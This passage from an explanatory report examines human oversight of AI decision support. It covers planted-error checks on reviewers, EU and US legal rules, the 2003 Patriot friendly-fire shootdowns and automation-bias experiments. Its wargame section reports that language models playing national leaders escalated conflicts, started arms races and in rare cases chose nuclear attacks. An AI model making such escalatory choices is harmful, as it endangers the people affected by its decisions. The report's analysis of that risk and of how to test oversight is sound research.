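| Wrong advice | 8 | 100 |
| Right advice rejected | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 7 | 1 |
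| Wrong advice accepted | 1 | 99 |

In the first office, the official catches seven of the eight errors. In the second, the official rejects one recommendation in a hundred more or less at random, and 99 errors get through. Both offices have the same acceptance rate because the rate depends on both the quality of the tool and the alertness of the reviewer.

Two checks can distinguish the two offices. In the first, someone who has not seen the advice re-examines a random sample of accepted cases. In a sample of 50, the first office would probably have no errors and the second about five. This measures how much wrong advice reviewers accept, but if no errors turn up, the original reviewer may have been alert or may have had no wrong advice to catch.

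The second check is to plant known errors. Airports do this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If a manager slips 20 wrong recommendations into each office's work, the first official should catch about 17 or 18, while the second will most likely catch none. An official who catches none of the 20 probably has a true detection rate below 14%, and one who catches 18 probably has a rate above 68%.

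Planted errors are informative only if they resemble the adviser's real ones. Catching an obviously absurd recommendation shows that an official is paying attention, but not that they check sources. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used more realistic faults in an experiment where people supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's work contained "silent" defects, which rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose. In one case, the code handled refunds differently from the instructions, and people had to notice this, correct it and check the correction. Some failed even after they had seen evidence of a defect.

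The regulator should therefore record where each planted error got through. If the official never opened the source, the remedy may be more time or a better link. If they opened it and saw nothing wrong, they may need training. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* supervised the agent better in the second round, which suggests that people can improve.

### A monitoring routine

The regulator could combine these checks in six steps:

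1. Log the official's first view, the advice and the final decision for every serious case, with the time spent and the version of the model. Officials' later explanations are no substitute, since people often leave out the AI's part.
2. Sort overrides by whether the advice was right. Ten overrides a month could be ten rescues or ten mistakes. Where the outcome stays unknown, an independent reviewer can judge the advice.
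3. Plant errors every quarter, with staff knowing that this happens but not when. A colleague should hold the list and reveal each error before an order goes out.
4. Schedule unaided work. van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The adviser can run silently on these cases, as in the trial.
5. Retest after every model update, on a fixed set of cases that the supplier has never seen.
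6. Write a stopping rule before it is needed, and name the person who has to apply it.

Unaided work is worth scheduling even though a small office can't measure its effect. By the earlier formula for statistical power, the regulator would need about 360 unaided cases in each of two periods to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%. The sessions mainly give staff practice, but they also show whether staff can still find the files and telephone numbers they would need in an outage.

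After a model update, a higher average score can hide new errors. If the old model was right on 170 of 200 test cases and the new one is right on 176, the new model may have fixed 18 errors and introduced 12. Those 12 are in cases the old model got right, which officials are least likely to check because they have had a year to learn where it was weak. Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that, for this reason, an update can make an AI more accurate but its users' decisions worse. The regulator should read the 12 new errors, warn staff about them, and insist on a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has done so.

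For the stopping rule, the regulator could plant ten errors a quarter and act if officials catch fewer than five. If officials' true detection rate is 70%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 5% of quarters. If the rate has dropped to 30%, the rule triggers 85% of the time. Failing this test isn't evidence that the tool is bad, so the regulator might keep the tool and have two people judge each case separately. It should suspend the tool if the audits find too much wrong advice, if an update fails its retest, or if one severe error reaches a signed order.

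### What the law requires

Besides addressing automation bias, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to learn from overrides, since some outcomes take longer to emerge.

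These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and policing. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date for high-risk AI built into products as 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was to allow technical standards to be ready first.

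EU data protection law already distinguishes between supporting a decision and making one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a firm cannot avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

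The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case where the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a score and a bank refused a loan. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A tool's legal status therefore depends on what people do with its output, even if it is called "decision support". The office with the absent reviewer might be making automated decisions without knowing it, and its record of planted errors would be good evidence of whether it is. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording *Article 22*, so users of such tools need to check the current text.

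Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, for example, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, argued in 2022 guidance that a clinician making an urgent decision may not have time for such a review.

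The American test requires only that a professional could check the advice, not that anyone does. In the earlier experiment, people seldom clicked on the links to sources. Software could meet the legal requirement and still have users who rely on it almost completely.

The official's withdrawal order probably falls outside all three sets of rules. It concerns a company rather than an individual, it isn't medical, and advice on withdrawing AI models doesn't obviously belong to any area in Annex III. The regulator's monitoring routine would therefore be voluntary.

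### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they expect people to recognize and correct an algorithm's errors, which people mostly can't do. The requirement still lets an agency answer criticism of a faulty tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, so a tool that might otherwise have been rejected goes into use. When the tool causes harm, the blame falls on the employee who approved the result rather than on the vendor or the managers who bought it.

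Holding only the official responsible can be unfair. An official who receives 40 recommendations a day and needs 20 minutes to check each one would need more than 13 hours to review them all. Only the official's name is on the orders, but whoever set that workload effectively decided that much of the advice would go unchecked.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the AI Act spreads responsibility more widely than many of the policies Green criticised. It puts duties on the provider that designs the system and on the organisation that chooses the reviewers, and a reviewer without training or authority would be evidence that the organisation broke the law. This answers part of the objection about blame but not the one about ability, because even when the provider makes oversight possible and the employer appoints a qualified person, that person can still miss most errors.

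Another reply is that people are worse at some kinds of oversight than others. In the experiments described earlier, written explanations helped people correct the AI's errors on logic questions but had no clear benefit on visual puzzles. This is a reason to test oversight task by task rather than give up on it. Green similarly recommends that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

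Removing the reviewer would not fix a bad tool, and it would leave nobody with the power to stop a disastrous order. But reviewers can make little use of that power if they can't see how the advice was produced. Several of the 17 scientists Ai2 interviewed checked AI output against the original publications as part of their work, and the institute concludes that even a correct result may be unsuitable if researchers can't inspect how an agent produced it.

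Green's criticism is most convincing where an agency offers human review as its main safeguard but has never measured how well it works. Planted errors would supply some of the missing evidence, though there will always be gaps for rare decisions. A regulator can deal with blame more directly. The manager who sets the caseload could sign a statement of how long each review should take, and the log would record how long officials actually had.

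## Supporting decisions in military and political crises

A commander in a crisis often can't allow more time to check advice, as a regulator usually can, because the other side sets the deadline. Researchers first proposed AI decision support as safety work with this setting in mind, where leaders and command centres must act fast on poor information and some of their options are irreversible.

Armed forces already use AI decision support tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps identify targets. Using it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

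### What makes a crisis different

Forecasts are harder to test in nuclear crises than in hospitals, because hospitals see thousands of similar patients, while nuclear crises are rare and differ from one another. Suppose an adviser gave a 5% chance of attack in each of 20 crises and no attack followed. If the true chance were 5%, this would happen 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it were 0.1%, this would happen 98% of the time. Twenty crises are therefore too few to show whether the adviser exaggerates the danger fiftyfold.

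An opponent can also feed the adviser false signals. Suppose its army moves fuel to the border four times as often before an attack as at other times. The movement then has a weight of log₂ 4 = +2 by the measure of evidence introduced earlier. If the opponent learns that the adviser watches fuel, it can move fuel as a bluff. It doesn't need to plant a document, because satellites will photograph real trucks. Once fuel moves equally often whether or not an attack is planned, the weight falls to log₂ 1 = 0, but an adviser that learned from older records will still count the movement as +2.

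If a leader orders a strike to prevent an attack, nobody can learn whether the attack would have happened without the strike, and researchers cannot randomise decisions about war the way they randomised bail cases.

Pressure to match a rival's speed can leave commanders with less time to think, even when AI tools speed up their staff's work. Suppose a command centre has ten minutes between a warning and the last moment to respond. Staff need six minutes to assemble a picture of events, which leaves four for discussion. An AI tool that assembles the picture in one minute would leave nine. But if each side fears that the other will use the same tool to act sooner, both may cut their deadlines to three minutes, which leaves only two for discussion.

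### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar, computers and missiles to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base from Iraq, killing both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which allied aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

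The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world instead of only the known threat from Iraq, and a jet descending towards its airfield met them. In principle, the crew could have discovered the mistake in several ways.

| Possible check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew didn't know |
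| Unencrypted IFF reply | All coalition aircraft used this kind of code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's system |
| Headquarters' picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery |
| Watching the object for longer | The system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the crew had learned to engage early |

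The crew's training had also taught them to trust the system, and had focused on recognising general threats rather than false alarms.

The lack of a reply looked like strong confirmation, but its strength depended on something the screen didn't show: how often an allied aircraft would fail to reply. Suppose that 200 allied aircraft descend towards a battery for every hostile missile, and that the criteria match 95% of missiles and 2% of aircraft. Missiles never reply. If 2% of aircraft also fail to reply, the odds that a silent match is a missile are

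0.95 : (200 × 0.02 × 0.02) = 0.95 : 0.08,

or about 92%. If missing codes and faulty equipment raise the failure rate to 20%, the odds are 0.95 : 0.8, or about 54%. These figures are invented, but the crew would have seen the same symbol and the same silence in both cases.

The British board listed eight contributory factors, from the classification criteria to the planning of flight routes. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

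Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The think tank CNAS, in its introduction to a report by the army psychologist John Hawley, attributes the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

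The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot missile defence system a "substantial success", crediting it with stopping eight or perhaps nine Iraqi missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, the board also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. Even a system that stops nearly every missile can endanger its own side when there are few missiles and many allied aircraft. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, a figure consistent with engaging two allied aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles.

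Teaching crews to distrust automated systems would not have been a safe remedy. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Misidentification remains a problem. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American jet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI systems*. Both pilots ejected safely.

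### What people do when a machine advises them

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, a simple version of the Patriot crew's task. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

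In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, those who know a little tend to trust it too much, and those who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it. People also switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which is worrying because decisions in crises are hard.

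But the curve only shows whom the advice influenced. These may not be the people it harmed, because switching answers isn't always a mistake. The advice was right about half the time, and participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, so switching would reduce their accuracy only slightly on average.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer from what they saw, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice and the comparison group in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds where the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for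 the comparison group.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Both groups appeared to reject right advice often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably too high, because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The public should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), but the analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to include rounds where right advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If the AI confirmed a participant's right answer and they kept it, they would then count as having rejected the advice.

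The cadets' better performance is encouraging, but it may not be due to their training. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the two surveys were three years apart. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission. Identifying an aircraft in a survey is much simpler than deciding whether to respond to a naval blockade.

### What models do when they decide

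Wargames with language models have mostly tested what a model would do if it were in command. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

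In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and often chose different individual actions. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the simulated members agreed too readily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices. A leader who used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers might therefore encounter very little disagreement.

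Newer models have not been reliably cautious either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends similar tests to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

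These results are a good reason not to let a model command anything, but they are much weaker evidence about how models would perform as advisers. A model that plays a leader has to choose a move, while an adviser could list the arguments against every move, including the one it recommends. Models may also treat a simulated crisis as fiction, where crises tend to get worse. And a real leader can ignore a model's advice, although the analysts in the farming-cooperative trial seldom did.

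None of these experiments tested experienced leaders handling a political crisis with advice from a modern language model. The evidence on people comes from an aircraft-recognition task, and the evidence on language models comes mostly from games in which the models made the decisions themselves.

### The case for and against a crisis adviser

An AI adviser can search more widely than a small staff under stress. In the Patriot case, it might have noticed that the battery lacked the identification codes that every coalition aircraft was using, and warned the crew that an aircraft's failure to reply was weaker evidence than usual that it was hostile. It could also supply base rates for false alarms.

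An AI adviser might be most valuable when it corrects a misperception, the kind of error behind the 1983 war scare. Suppose a leader thinks a rival is mobilising for an attack. The adviser points out that the rival has held exercises in the same week for three years, and that this year's mobilisation began two days after the leader's own side moved ships. These facts give the leader a reason to telephone the rival before acting, though they don't prove that the rival is harmless.

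However, a single number can make people overlook how little they know. In the invented Patriot calculation, changing one unobserved figure moved the probability from 92% to 54%. An adviser that displayed only "92%" would be giving a precise answer that depended on a guess. It would be safer to show the range and name the figure that causes it, so that someone could try to find out its true value.

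A small lean towards escalation in the advice each side receives could also add up, even if no single recommendation seemed extreme. Suppose each side responds to the other's last move with one that is 0.9 times as forceful. The tenth response is then about a third as forceful as the original move (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If both sides' advisers raise each response to 1.1 times the force of the last move, the tenth is about 2.6 times as forceful as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

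A defence ministry could look for such a lean in exercises, using the repeated runs and the coin-flip test described earlier. In the coin-flip test, the adviser would favour pressure when advising some teams and restraint when advising others.

The case for an AI adviser is strongest when leaders have days to decide, because staff can then check its sources, question its assumptions and contact the other side. It is weakest when a crew has only a minute, because they can't examine a new argument in that time. Most of the help then has to come earlier, for example from software that finds a missing code before the shift begins.

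### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised that a person will decide. In October 2024, a U.S. national security memorandum prohibited using AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A month later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation appeared in a White House statement and was echoed in China's official summary, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

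In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The agreement could help more in a crisis than a general promise because it would give officials someone to call about an ambiguous event.

The November 2026 agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi appears to go beyond nuclear weapons, but its main source is a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (the administration's term for super intelligence), but also that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover the choice of a single target, while the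 second might cover only the decision to start an operation.

China's written account of the meeting is broader and vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

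The wording matters because governments can define human control very loosely. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off after launch. By that definition, a weapon that picks its own targets isn't autonomous if someone can still shut it off.

Some international texts call for more than a person's presence. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons also called for measures to detect and correct that bias. Neither text specifies how many errors a trained operator should be able to catch, so a government could run a short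 course and claim to have complied.

### Why a signature is not enough

The Tornado shootdown would have met the standard Bessent described, because a human was involved, had the authority to hold fire and followed the rules. But the crew lacked the information they needed to choose well.

The earlier figures show how much this matters. Suppose that losing the battery and shooting down an allied aircraft are equally bad, at 100 units each. A missile gets through 10% of the time if the crew fire at once and 25% if they wait 20 seconds. If the object is an aircraft, firing at once destroys it, while waiting gives the system time to correct its mistake in 80% of cases.

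| Chance that the object is a missile | Expected loss from firing at once | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 17 | 25 |
| 54% | 51 | 23 |

The crew should fire at 92% and wait at 54%. Which figure applies depends on how often allied aircraft fail to reply, and the crew didn't know that. Their approval would have looked the same in either case, so a record of it can't show whether their choice was informed.

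Other people had also made much of the decision before the minute began, when they wrote the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that generates lists of suspected combatants. They argue that early reports of operators having only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, the person who approves a strike controls less than the person who sets the confidence level. An official who wants to know whether humans are in control should ask who chose that level, what error rate they expected, and whether the person approving the strike knows that rate.

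Human approval of a system's recommendations can become less meaningful when the system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew whose system has been right for months may be the least prepared for an error. Exercises should therefore include false alarms that look like real attacks, and instructors should record both whether crews fire and whether they find the missing evidence.

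Some of the best remedies do not depend on anyone's judgement under pressure. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm with a controller after take-off that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system is working, while there is still time to act on a fault.
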